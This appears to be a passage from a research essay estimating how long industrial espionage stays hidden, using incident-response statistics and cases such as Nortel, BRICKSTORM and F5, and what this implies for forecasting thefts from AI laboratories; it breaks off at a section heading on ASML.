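# How Long Industrial Espionage Stays Hidden, and What That Implies for Theft from AI Laboratories

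## What is measured and why AI forecasters need it

Industrial espionage is the theft of a company's confidential material by an outsider, such as a hacker, or an insider, such as an employee. Victims often don't notice for months or years, the public usually hears later still, and some thefts never become public. This delay is a problem for AI forecasters as well as security staff, because forecasters have only public information to work from. They want to know the lead, meaning the number of months by which one group of developers' best models precede equally capable models from another group.

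The American lead over China gets the most attention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on an index combining many benchmarks, estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. NDTV reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for the leading Chinese models that anyone can download.

Such figures compare released models and don't show how each developer reached its level of capability. Suppose a Chinese company stole a training method in 2024 and used it in a model it released in 2025. The seven-month gap already reflects that theft. Without it the gap might have been nine or ten months, so a forecaster who expects American companies to tighten their security should expect the gap to widen. Suppose another company copied an unreleased American model last month but has not used it yet. The seven-month figure does not reflect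 that theft, and the gap could shrink abruptly once the company uses the copy. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats the theft of unreleased internal models as the real risk to American interests, more than anything that might happen to public products such as ChatGPT.

Some AI forecasts include theft. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) keeps China about six months behind the best internal American models until early 2027, when China steals one of them. Dean expects the US government to find out within a month. Dean also assumes that about 0.5% of the American staff with access to important secrets are leaking them to China, as spies or under coercion, and that this share peaks at 1% in 2026. These are all guesses about how espionage usually goes, and they can be checked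 against real cases with known dates.

### Three dates and the intervals between them

A compromise occurs when an outsider or insider gains confidential material without permission. Dwell time runs from the start of the compromise to its detection, by the victim or by someone who tells the victim. Disclosure lag runs from detection to public knowledge. Concealment time is the sum of the two.

In an invented example, an engineer at a chip-design firm begins copying design files for a competitor in March 2021. The firm's security team finds the copies in September 2023, and the firm dismisses the engineer and calls the police but says nothing in public. In June 2025 prosecutors publish an indictment. The dwell time is 30 months, the disclosure lag 21 months and the concealment time 51 months. From September 2023 the firm could at least tighten its security. An analyst trying to judge the competitor's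 progress could not learn of the theft until June 2025, more than four years after the copying began, and any estimate the analyst published in between was missing a fact that would have changed it.

Dwell time depends mostly on how good the victim is at noticing theft. Disclosure lag depends on the choices of managers, prosecutors and governments, so it can be very long even when a firm has excellent detection. Outside forecasters should care most about the sum of the two.

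The start is usually the least reliable of the three dates. Reed (2023), writing for IBM, gives the security industry's usual definition of dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in the target's environment before detection. This definition works for hackers, but investigators often cannot find the day of entry. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on breaches the Google-owned firm investigated in 2025, describes intruders who stayed for more than a year in networks whose owners kept activity logs for a standard 90 days. When the logs of the break-in are gone, investigators can say only that the intruder was inside by a certain date, so the recorded dwell time is a minimum. The definition does not work for insiders, because employees are supposed to be there. Their dwell time has to be counted from when they begin to steal, and a court case will normally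 establish only the copying that prosecutors can prove.

Detection is easier to date, though the victim often learns of the intrusion from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases. An outside organisation notified the victim in 34%, and the attackers did so in the other 14%, as extortionists tend to do. Dwell time continues if an intelligence service learns of a theft but does not tell the victim, because the victim is no better off.

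A theft can become public knowledge in several ways. A newspaper may publish a leak from somebody inside the company, often with few dates and no names. The company may make a statement, in wording that it chooses. An indictment tends to be more precise about who copied what and when, but prosecutors decide when it appears. An archive may open decades later, perhaps because the state that ran the spies has collapsed, and its files can expose thefts that the victim never noticed. Such a theft is detected and made public at the same time, so the disclosure lag is zero and the dwell time is the whole concealment time. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that the victim was candid.

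### What a thief can take from an AI company

The most tangible target is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further for new purposes, without repeating the research behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American think tank RAND, describes this as immediate, deployable capability. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them. A thief who copied the best model in existence would erase the owner's lead on the day it got the copy running. The gap would begin to reopen with the owner's next model, unless the thief could build on what it had stolen.

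Algorithmic insights are methods and design knowledge that let a developer train a better model with the same resources. They include new model architectures, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training run, and methods for running it cheaply. A thief can apply a stolen insight to successive generations of its own models, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. The thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use the insight, so a small group without them might have to sell it to somebody better equipped.

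The RAND study also gives a rough sense of what an insight is worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. A stolen technique that halves the requirement therefore saves a rival about eight months of research into methods. It closes less of the lead than that, because leading developers also increase their computing power about fivefold a year, on RAND's figures. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from methods, that makes effective computing power grow about fifteenfold a year, or double about every three months. The stolen technique would therefore close about three months of the lead, which is still a large part of a seven-month lead. Rivals discover some insights independently within weeks, while others stay valuable for years. If a theft is discovered after five years,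 everybody may already be using the stolen method, but the theft may still have mattered a great deal in the first year.

Weights and insights also differ in how much data a thief has to take. Dean puts the weights of a leading model at around two terabytes, and treats the loss of one kilobyte of a month's most important secrets, less than a page of text, as a serious leak. About a thousand employees at a leading company could probably reproduce such secrets from memory. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Company logs would not record such a leak. Thefts of insights therefore seem likely to have longer dwell times than thefts of weights, and to go permanently undetected more often. This is an inference from how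 each can be stolen, and a count of cases cannot easily confirm it.

The remaining target is the model's outputs. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the first learns to imitate the second. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models, but a competitor can also collect another company's outputs against its rules and use them to bring its own model closer to the original at lower cost. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell from outside how much closer, and the gain probably varies with the copying company's skill. Distillation fits the word "theft" less neatly than the others do, because the company sends these outputs to its customers every day. The same article notes that whether they count as trade secrets is legally unsettled, though this matters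 less to a forecaster than distillation's effect on the lead.

Distillation also shows that the public can learn of a practice in stages. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected with the Chinese developer DeepSeek were extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface. In January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, the White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described a much wider pattern. The disclosure lag is about a year at most if measured to January 2025, and more than a year if measured to February 2026. January 2025 is the better choice, because a forecaster could have begun to adjust then.

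### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Anyone who collects dated cases in order to learn how long theft stays hidden meets two distortions.

The first is that recent thefts with long concealment times are missing from the data, because a theft is recorded only once it is public. Statisticians call this right truncation. Suppose that ten thefts began in each year from 2021 to 2025, and that half of them take one year to become public and the other half take eight. At the end of 2026, an observer would see only the 25 thefts that came out after one year and would conclude that thefts surface quickly. The true average is four and a half years, and the other 25 thefts would become public between 2029 and 2033.

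The problem is especially bad for AI because the thefts that bear on today's lead happened in the last few years and have had the least time to come to light. A 2023 theft that stays hidden for five years will not become public until 2028. Older cases help because even long-hidden thefts from the 1980s have had time to surface, but companies then kept their secrets on paper, so they are a weaker guide to AI laboratories. Statisticians can correct for part of the bias if they know when each theft began. The fraction of thefts that will never become public (the never-discovered share) has to be estimated from other evidence, because neither this correction nor more time will reveal those thefts.

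Betting markets on AI theft also miss thefts that stay hidden. On the prediction site Manifold, the question *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* stood at 41% in May 2026. It resolves to yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses, before 2027, a cyberattack in which it believes somebody stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. A trader who was certain that such a theft had happened that spring, but expected it to stay hidden for two years, should bet on no. The price is therefore a forecast of disclosure, and reading it as the probability of theft will probably give an estimate that is too low.

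The other distortion comes from fame. People remember espionage cases partly because they lasted a long time. A spy who went unnoticed for twenty years gets books and documentaries, while a clerk caught in the first week gets a paragraph in a local newspaper. A list drawn up from memory, or from histories of espionage, will therefore contain too many long cases and too many successful ones. Dean's figure of 0.5% for compromised staff is at risk of this bias because the forecast justifies it by comparison with the Manhattan Project. Historians have counted that project's spies because they stole so much, and nobody works out a spy rate for a laboratory that had none. As a typical rate for secret research, 0.5% is probably too high. It may still be reasonable for a leading AI company, because such a company is not a typical target and because the figure leaves out any Manhattan Project spies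 who were never identified.

Truncation makes the typical concealment time look too short and fame makes it look too long, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, because they affect different periods. Recent cases are mostly ones that were discovered quickly, because the others are still hidden, while old cases are mostly ones that stayed hidden for a long time, because the others have been forgotten. In a plot of a mixed collection by year, concealment times will therefore appear to fall steadily towards the present even if nothing about espionage or security has changed. A forecaster could easily mistake that trend for evidence that companies now catch thieves faster.

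Incident-response firms' records avoid the bias towards famous cases because they cover the intrusions that clients hire the firms to investigate, including ordinary ones. They still omit intrusions that nobody has detected.

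## Dwell times reported by incident responders

Companies hire incident responders to work out how an intruder got into their network, what the intruder took and how to get the intruder out. Mandiant has published statistics from its cases since 2010 in an annual report, M-Trends. In the latest edition, the median dwell time for 2025 is 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage cases.

### How Mandiant compiles its figures

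The full edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), covers targeted attacks that the firm's consultants spent more than 500,000 hours investigating in 2025. The published percentages are consistent with a total of about 410 intrusions. Mandiant counts each intrusion in the year it was investigated, so the 2025 figures include some that began years earlier. Technology companies were the largest group of clients, at 17% of investigations, and some of the attackers targeted companies that develop AI.

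Investigators date the start of an intrusion by the earliest trace they can find, which Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) calls the "first evidence of compromise." These traces are lost when companies delete old logs, and some intruders destroy them on purpose. One suspected state-sponsored group in Mandiant's recent cases wiped login records, falsified the timestamps on files and deleted its malware from disk while the program kept running in memory. The group went unnoticed for several years. Recorded dwell times therefore tend to be too short, probably most of all for the most skilled intruders.

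M-Trends also measures dwell time from the break-in, which may come long before any theft, and many intruders never steal anything. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its 2025 investigations. In many of those, the intruders wanted passwords and technical details that would help them move further into the network. At most a minority of the cases, then, involved the theft of industrial secrets.

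Dwell time varies with who notices the intrusion first. In 2025 the median was nine days when the victim found the intrusion itself and 25 days when someone else told it. The second group includes cases in which the attackers announced themselves, for which the median was seven days. In the 2018 edition, Mandiant acknowledged that companies that learned of the intrusion from somebody else are probably overrepresented among its clients, because a company that missed an intruder is less likely to trust itself to investigate. This would make the firm's figures somewhat too long for detected intrusions in general.

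Mandiant reports a median dwell time because a few extreme cases would distort an average. The median suits a security manager who wants to know how quickly a typical company notices a typical intruder, but the extreme cases matter a good deal for forecasting the theft of AI secrets.

### The series from 2011 to 2025

The table gives the medians in days, from the 2026 edition. The last column includes notification by the attackers.

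| Year | All cases | Victim noticed first | Someone else told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
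| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

The years are approximate. The 2017 figure covers October 2016 to September 2017, and the 2021 figure covers October 2020 to December 2021 (Google Cloud, 2022).

Median dwell times have fallen partly because victims now find more of the intrusions themselves, and those intrusions tend to be shorter. Victims found 6% of intrusions themselves in the 2011 figures and 52% in 2025. But the medians also fell steeply after 2015 regardless of who found the intrusion, so this change cannot explain the whole fall.

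The increase in Mandiant's median dwell time from 11 days to 14 in 2025 was the third in the series, and the largest. The median had also risen from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017, a change Mandiant called essentially flat at the time, and from 10 days to 11 in 2024 (Kutscher, 2025). FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report* mistakenly calls the 2025 increase "the first reversal since 2010." The error may come from *M-Trends 2025*, because Mandiant (2025) wrongly described the 2024 rise as the first since it began publishing in 2010.

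Median dwell time can rise because more old intrusions are being found, even if companies' security hasn't worsened. In 2017 the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175. Mandiant attributed this to police forces that had begun to warn more victims, exposing attacks that had been running for a long time. Security Intelligence's *Nearly half of organizations targeted again within a year* quotes Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president, who welcomed these discoveries but conceded that they had raised the median. If an intelligence agency started to search AI companies' networks for old break-ins, the companies' recorded dwell times could rise sharply in the same year that their security improved.

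Mandiant attributes the 2025 rise in median dwell time largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs and send their wages to the regime. Cases of both kinds had a median of 122 days. Espionage groups also made up 16% of the attackers that Mandiant encountered, up from 8% in 2024. But the share of cases lasting more than six months fell from about 13% to under 12%, while the share lasting between a week and six months rose from about 42% to 47%. The median rose mainly because of intrusions that lasted a few months, and multi-year cases contributed little.

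### Why the overall median misleads about espionage

The usual explanation for short dwell times is ransomware. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money, so they have to reveal themselves to collect it. SecurityWeek reported that in Mandiant's 2020 cases the median dwell time was five days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else. The overall median of 24 days was about half the non-ransomware figure.

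That effect has since shrunk. Ransomware made up 13% of the 2025 investigations and had a median dwell time of nine days. Without those cases, the median is still between 8 and 30 days, because about 40% of the other intrusions also lasted a week or less. Removing ransomware therefore no longer gives a usable estimate of how long spies stay hidden.

The bigger problem is that the median doesn't reflect how long the longest intrusions last. In a made-up set of eleven intrusions with dwell times of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 20, 40, 700 and 1,500 days, the median is 10 days and the mean is about 210. The two longest cases account for 95% of the total dwell time, but the median would be the same if each had lasted only 15 days. If both had lasted twice as long, the mean would have risen to about 410 days and the median would still be 10.

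The median also depends on the mix of cases. If the same responders take on four more clients, each with a three-day ransomware attack, the total rises to fifteen cases and the median falls from 10 days to 6. A press release could present this drop as faster detection, although nobody has caught the two long-term intruders any sooner.

Mandiant's real distribution has the same general shape. Roughly 6% of the 2025 cases, or about 25 intrusions, had lasted more than a year, and one had probably lasted more than five. The share lasting more than a year has fallen from about a fifth in 2018 and 2019, although a growing number of short cases would lower it even if the number of long ones stayed the same.

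For studying theft by states, the 122-day median for espionage cases is a much better starting point than the 14-day median. Half of the espionage cases lasted longer than 122 days, and one suspected Iranian group that targets aerospace and defence companies kept its access to some victims for two years or more. Mandiant's 393-day figure for intrusions with the BRICKSTORM malware is an average, which a few very long cases can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the 122-day median.

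In Dean's scenario, the US government learns within a month that China has stolen a leading AI model. Half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for more than four months. The comparison is loose, because Mandiant counts from the break-in rather than the theft, and because copying two terabytes of weights is easier to notice than reading someone's email. A month still looks optimistic, unless American intelligence agencies hear of the theft from their own sources in China.

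### Other responders' figures

Other security firms also publish median dwell times, which differ largely because of whose intrusions they count. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* collects several. Unit 42, the response team of Palo Alto Networks, reported a median of seven days for 2024, down from 13 the year before and 26.5 in 2021. Sophos reported a median of two days across all its cases in its 2025 study.

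The Sophos figure combines cases from incident response, where a client calls after something has gone wrong, with cases from a monitoring service, where Sophos staff watch a customer's network continuously. For intrusions without ransomware, the median dwell time was 11.5 days among the response clients and one day among the monitored customers.

Constant monitoring probably explains some of the tenfold gap in dwell time. But a monitoring team also stops many small intrusions on the first day that would never have led an unmonitored company to call for help, and each of these lowers the median. An AI company with a good security team would presumably catch ordinary intruders about as fast as the monitored customers do. These figures are weaker evidence of how fast it would catch spies, because they favour routers and similar devices that cannot run the usual monitoring software, as *M-Trends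 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes.

The three firms' overall medians of 2, 7 and 11 days cover roughly the same period and don't contradict one another, and averaging them would not give a better estimate for espionage. Mandiant's separate 122-day figure is more useful for that than any of the three, even though it rests on fewer cases.

### What responders' figures leave out

The 122-day median covers only espionage intrusions that someone detected, and the spies behind undetected intrusions were probably better at hiding.

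Because Mandiant groups cases by the year of investigation, growth in espionage would also make its reported dwell times too short. If intrusions doubled every year, and victims found half of them within weeks and the other half after three years, the quick finds would make up 89% of the intrusions discovered in any given year. The slow finds would date from three years earlier, when there were only an eighth as many intrusions. A later section discusses how to correct for thefts that nobody has found yet.

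Incident responders' data also include almost no employees who copy files they are authorized to open. Insiders accounted for 6% of Mandiant's 2025 intrusions where it could identify the way in, and most of them were North Korean IT workers. An employer may never notice that an engineer downloaded design documents before joining a competitor, and if it does, it may need a lawyer more than a malware specialist. Such cases appear in court records instead. Those records cover a different population and are also incomplete, because the employer has to notice and report the theft and prosecutors have to decide they can prove it. M-Trends dwell times are therefore not a reliable estimate of how long it takes to catch an insider.

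Responders' figures also cover only the time up to detection. Mandiant removes details that would identify its clients, so an outsider cannot match a case to a later news story, or tell whether there was one, and nobody can calculate a disclosure lag from M-Trends. The anonymity does allow the sample to include intrusions that the victims have kept quiet about, which a collection of press reports would miss.

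## Network intrusions at Nortel, F5 and the BRICKSTORM victims

When a victim's name is public, an outsider can measure the disclosure lag as well as the dwell time. Hackers were in the network of Nortel, a Canadian telecom equipment maker, by 2000. An employee noticed in 2004, and the public learned of it in February 2012, three years after Nortel filed for bankruptcy. The dwell time was at least four years, the disclosure lag about eight and the concealment time about twelve.

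### Nortel

Most of what the public knows about the Nortel intrusion comes from a Wall Street Journal article of 14 February 2012. Much of that article relies on Brian Shields, who had worked at Nortel for 19 years and led its internal investigation. Other outlets repeated the story the same day, in pieces such as *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012), so the many articles about Nortel amount to little more than a single source.

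According to the Benton Institute's *Chinese Hackers Suspected In Long-Term Nortel Breach*, a summary of the Journal's report, the hackers used seven passwords stolen from top executives, including the chief executive. They downloaded technical papers, research and development reports, business plans and employees' emails. They also hid spying software so deeply in some employees' computers that investigators took years to grasp the extent of the problem. Shields dated the intrusion to 2000 at the latest, so the four-year dwell time is a minimum.

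After discovering the intrusion, Nortel "did nothing from a security standpoint" apart from resetting the seven passwords, according to an internal report quoted by the Journal and repeated by SecurityWeek. In 2009, five years after the discovery, Shields found hidden spyware on company laptops that was sending emails and other sensitive information to servers near Beijing, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012).

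Detection therefore did not end the theft. Dwell time ends at detection, which came in 2004, but the hackers seem to have had some access for at least five more years. An estimate of how much they could have collected based on dwell time would therefore count only four years out of nine or more. Dwell time is a good measure of how long a thief can work only if the victim responds properly to the detection, which Nortel's managers did not do.

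The story came out because Shields, a former Nortel employee, talked to a reporter. CRN's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Snooped On Nortel For Years* reports that, according to Shields, Nortel did not tell prospective buyers about the hack when it sold itself off in pieces. Avaya, Ciena, Ericsson and Genband all bought parts of the company, and they had more reason to ask about its security than any outside analyst, and more power to get an answer. If Shields had kept quiet, the theft might well never have become public.

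The hackers' identity is less certain. Route Fifty quotes Graham Cluley of the security firm Sophos, who warned against assuming that they were Chinese merely because the data went to China. An outside forensics expert who had worked on the investigation was much more confident, describing them as recent graduates of a Chinese polytechnic who had been deep in debt and had become rich by 2009. This detailed description comes from an earlier Financial Post article reposted by the blog China Watch Canada (2017), and nobody appears to have published the evidence for it.

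The timing of Nortel's collapse doesn't fit well with the theft as its cause. Shields traced the hackers back to 2000, when the company was worth more than $300 billion. Nortel lost most of its value in 2001 and 2002, when telephone companies stopped buying equipment and its American rival Lucent collapsed too. A competitor could hardly have turned stolen research into products that quickly. In 2004 Nortel also had an accounting scandal, which forced it to restate its results and led to the chief executive losing his job. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2009.

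The theft could have done more harm later in the decade if a rival used Nortel's business plans to win contracts, but no public evidence ties the documents to any competitor's product or bid. The case is good evidence that a large theft can stay out of public view for twelve years, but we can learn little from it about how much such a theft helps the thief.

### BRICKSTORM

Unlike Nortel's managers, who knew about their intruders and did little, most victims of BRICKSTORM did not know they had been hacked. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to a system, and suspected Chinese state hackers have used it against American organisations. Google published its account of the campaign, *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), on 24 September 2025. Mandiant had been investigating these intrusions since March of that year at law firms, software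 providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. The intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average.

The hackers were especially interested in email. At some victims they read the mailboxes of software developers and system administrators, and at others the mailboxes of people whose work related to China's economic or espionage interests. In several cases they also used valid login details to download source code repositories. Yoder and colleagues suspect that the hackers wanted technology companies' data partly to find new flaws in their products and to reach their customers. Their aim may have been further hacking more than copying a product. An AI company keeps many of its training methods in the same kind of repository, so an intruder with this access could take them just as easily.

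The average BRICKSTORM intruder was inside the network for 393 days, longer than most companies keep their activity logs. The usual 90 days of logs cover less than a quarter of that time. Some companies keep logs for 360 days, but even those would miss the first 33 days, including the break-in. More detailed records expire sooner. Mandiant found that the full record of activity on a company's computers typically lasts 7 to 30 days.

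Because the early logs were gone, investigators in many of the cases could not establish how the intruders got in. A company that doesn't know how intruders entered can't be sure it has blocked that route. The recorded dwell times are also minimums, so the true average may exceed 393 days. Nobody can fully list what the intruders took, either. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has no evidence of theft when the evidence would have been in logs it deleted months earlier. Outsiders should ask how far back the records go before taking comfort from such a statement.

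In several cases the intruders had also removed BRICKSTORM from the victim's systems before anybody looked, and investigators found it only in old backups. A company that had no old backups, or never searched them, would have found no malware and no logs of the break-in, and would presumably have concluded that nothing had happened. Such companies very likely exist, but nobody can count them.

At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the company had begun its investigation, and set it to stay silent until a date months later. They were evidently watching the response and planning to keep their access after it ended.

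### Cases reported in 2026

In February 2026, Google's *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo et al., 2026) reported that a related group had been exploiting an unknown flaw in a Dell data-recovery product since at least mid-2024. Dell released a fix the same day, so the group had been able to use the flaw for about a year and a half. Investigators again could not confirm how the hackers had first entered the victims' networks. In September 2025 the group replaced BRICKSTORM with a newer program that is harder to analyse. Ukhanov and colleagues don't know whether it had planned the change or was reacting to the investigations.

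Google knew of fewer than a dozen organisations attacked through the Dell flaw, and of dozens of American BRICKSTORM victims overall, but these counts include only discovered cases. In CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers exploited a Dell zero-day for 18 months before anyone noticed*, the Google analyst Austin Larsen said that much of the groups' activity probably remains unknown and that other organisations were likely compromised without realising it. He also thought the hackers were probably still active in some networks that victims had already cleaned. Google sells such investigations, so its analysts have a commercial reason to stress what is still hidden. But they also know the campaign better than almost anyone outside it, and the backup discoveries are a separate reason to think Larsen is right.

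In September 2025, the security firm Volexity found an intrusion at one victim that had begun at least 18 months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026). The victim removed the intruders, but they came back using stolen administrator credentials. Further investigation showed that they had also broken into the outside firm that managed the victim's computer systems, at around the same time as the original intrusion, and Volexity believes they reached the victim through it. The victim could not have found that origin by searching only its own network. The public account, which did not name the victim, came out in June 2026, about nine months after the discovery.

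*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes hackers who used an unnamed organisation's web server on 11 April 2024 and kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, nearly 17 months later. The intrusion may have lasted longer, because the hackers could already control the server on 11 April and CISA could not tell how or when they had gained control.

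The public knows that these two intrusions happened, so in a narrow sense the disclosure lag has ended. But because the victims are described only as "an organisation", an outside forecaster learns almost nothing about whether a particular company has lost its secrets, and for that purpose the theft is still hidden.

Reports have also linked Google's 393-day average to two different groups. Yoder and colleagues attribute BRICKSTORM to a group Google calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups, while Mandiant's later annual report gives the same figure for a group called UNC6201. Google says the two overlap but does not treat them as one. The figure almost certainly comes from one set of investigations in which the group's label changed, so a collection of dwell times should include it only once.

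### F5

F5, a Seattle company, makes products that manage and protect the internet traffic of large organisations. Its customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500. F5 appears to be one of the few publicly named BRICKSTORM victims.

F5 gave firm dates for the discovery and disclosure of its breach in a regulatory filing, *Form 8-K* (2025). It learned of the intruders on 9 August 2025 and disclosed them on 15 October, a disclosure lag of 67 days. State-backed hackers had gained "long-term, persistent access" to the systems that F5 uses to develop BIG-IP, its main product line, and to an internal library of engineering documents. They took some of the source code, information about flaws that F5 was still fixing, and technical details about a small percentage of its customers.

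F5's filing gives no date for the break-in, so the timing comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people F5 had briefed. Bloomberg first reported that F5 had told customers the hackers were inside for at least 12 months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A few days later, it reported that they had broken in during late 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The two accounts are compatible because the first gives only a minimum. If the second is right, the dwell time was about 20 months and the concealment time about 22.

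According to the same article, the hackers entered through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against its own advice to customers. They then used BRICKSTORM to keep their access, and went almost completely quiet for more than a year. One of Bloomberg's sources called this a common way to beat companies that delete expensive logs after about a year. If the hackers were waiting for logs to be deleted, a company that extends its log retention from 90 days to 12 months may only make a patient intruder wait longer.

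The quiet period also makes it unclear when the theft took place, and F5 has not published the date. The hackers might have had the source code for more than a year and a half before F5 noticed, if they copied it in the first weeks, or for only weeks or months, if they waited until the summer of 2025.

F5 wrote that it had no evidence that the hackers had altered its source code, and outside security firms reviewed this finding and agreed. It also reported no evidence that they had reached its customer-relations or financial systems. The first finding is stronger because reviewers can examine the code itself. The second depends much more on logs, and the logs for the early part of the intrusion may no longer have existed.

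F5's later statement, *Lessons we are learning from our security incident*, describes putting monitoring software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of the company's own network and offering the same protection to customers. Such devices have mostly gone unmonitored, which is a large part of why BRICKSTORM worked. If more companies monitor them, similar intruders may be detected sooner, though they will presumably look for other unmonitored equipment.

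### The dates side by side

| Victim | Intruders inside by | Victim noticed | Public learned | Dwell time | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel | 2000 | 2004 | February 2012 | at least 4 years | about 8 years |
| F5 | late 2023 | 9 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | about 20 months | 67 days |
| Volexity's unnamed victim | about March 2024 | September 2025 | June 2026, without a name | at least 18 months | about 9 months |
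| CISA's unnamed victim | 11 April 2024 | not published | 4 December 2025, without a name | probably about 17 months | unknown |

The three recent intrusions lasted far longer than Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage cases. The difference is partly a selection effect, because security firms and governments choose to write about striking cases.

The three cases are also less independent than they look, and for estimating how long such campaigns last, they are closer to one observation than to three. They began between late 2023 and spring 2024, and the two with published detection dates were detected within about two months of each other, in August and September 2025. By then investigators had begun to learn how to recognise BRICKSTORM. When Google published a scanning tool that September, Mandiant already knew of several customers who had found the program by searching their backups for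 its known characteristics. When defenders learn to recognise one group's methods, they find many of its intrusions at once, so the dwell times all end at about the same time. If defenders had learned to recognise BRICKSTORM a year later, each of these dwell times might have been about a year longer.

Given this pattern, several years without reports of theft from AI companies could mean that little theft occurred, or that nobody has yet worked out how the current thieves operate. If the second explanation is right, several old thefts may come to light within a few months of each other.

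### When an American company has to tell the public

F5's disclosure lag was shorter than Nortel's, partly because the law had changed. When Nortel found its intruders, no American rule dealt specifically with reporting cyber incidents to investors. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, first published guidance on the subject in October 2011, four months before the Journal's article. The SEC adopted a binding rule in 2023, and most listed companies had to follow it from that December.

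When F5 filed, the rule required a listed company to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, which could be well after the company found the intruders. An incident was material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company had to decide "without unreasonable delay", but the rule set no number of days. The report had to cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business.

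The rule lets a company delay disclosure for up to 30 days if the US attorney general decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The attorney general can extend this by another 30 days, and in extraordinary cases involving national security by a further 60. Any longer delay needs the SEC's permission. The exception can therefore account for a lag of about four months, but not for one of several years.

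The Justice Department approved a delay for F5 on 12 September 2025, and the company filed its report 33 days later, which roughly fits a single 30-day delay. The department has to act before the company's deadline passes, so if everybody followed the rule, F5 must have judged the incident material no earlier than 8 September, about a month after finding the hackers. F5 therefore spent about a month of the 67 days investigating and deciding whether the incident was material, and the government allowed about another month.

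The delay probably served a purpose, because an earlier announcement might have prompted other hackers to look for F5's unfixed flaws before customers could protect themselves. On the day F5 disclosed the breach, the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to find and update their F5 products within a week, and its British counterpart issued an alert. But people who bought F5 shares in September did so without knowing about the breach, and the shares fell by more than 10% on 16 October as the market reacted to the news.

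Google published its account of BRICKSTORM on 24 September, more than six weeks after F5 learned of its intruders and three weeks before the public did. A careful reader could learn from the report that hackers were stealing source code from American technology companies, but not that F5 was affected.

The rule probably would not have exposed Nortel. Managers who thought resetting seven passwords was an adequate response might also have decided the incident was not material, and outsiders would have had no way to check. The rule shortens the lag mainly for companies that take an intrusion seriously.

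Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A stolen training technique could save a competitor several months of research and still make no visible difference to the profits of a company the size of Google, so its lawyers could reasonably conclude that it did not need to tell investors. Because the test protects shareholders, a company may not have to disclose a theft that matters a great deal to the American lead in AI.

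The rule covers only companies that file reports with the SEC, in practice mainly those with publicly traded shares or bonds. Private companies have no equivalent general duty. All fifty US states have data breach laws, but these cover personal information, such as Social Security numbers, and don't apply if hackers copy only a company's own code and research notes. The company's contracts may require it to tell certain customers. If it does defence work, it may also have to notify the Defense Department, which does not normally publish such reports. Newer AI laws, covered later with the theft of model weights, add some duties to inform the authorities.

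Even a listed company only has to report incidents that occur on or through its information systems. An engineer who describes a training method to a competitor over dinner has not caused a cyber incident, however valuable the method is.

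## Thefts from chipmakers: ASML, NXP, Samsung and TSMC

Employees took secrets from ASML, Samsung and TSMC, and hackers took them from NXP. The theft at TSMC became public about two years after it began, the one at NXP after six years and the one at Samsung after eight. At ASML the delay was roughly one, three or four years, depending on whether a court filing counts as public knowledge.

Chipmaking is a useful comparison for AI because chipmakers' most valuable secrets resemble algorithmic insights. The recipe for a chip has hundreds of steps, and many engineers know parts of it. A competitor that learns the recipe can use the knowledge in later generations of its own chips, but it still needs factories and skilled staff, much as an AI developer needs computing power to use a stolen training method.

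### ASML

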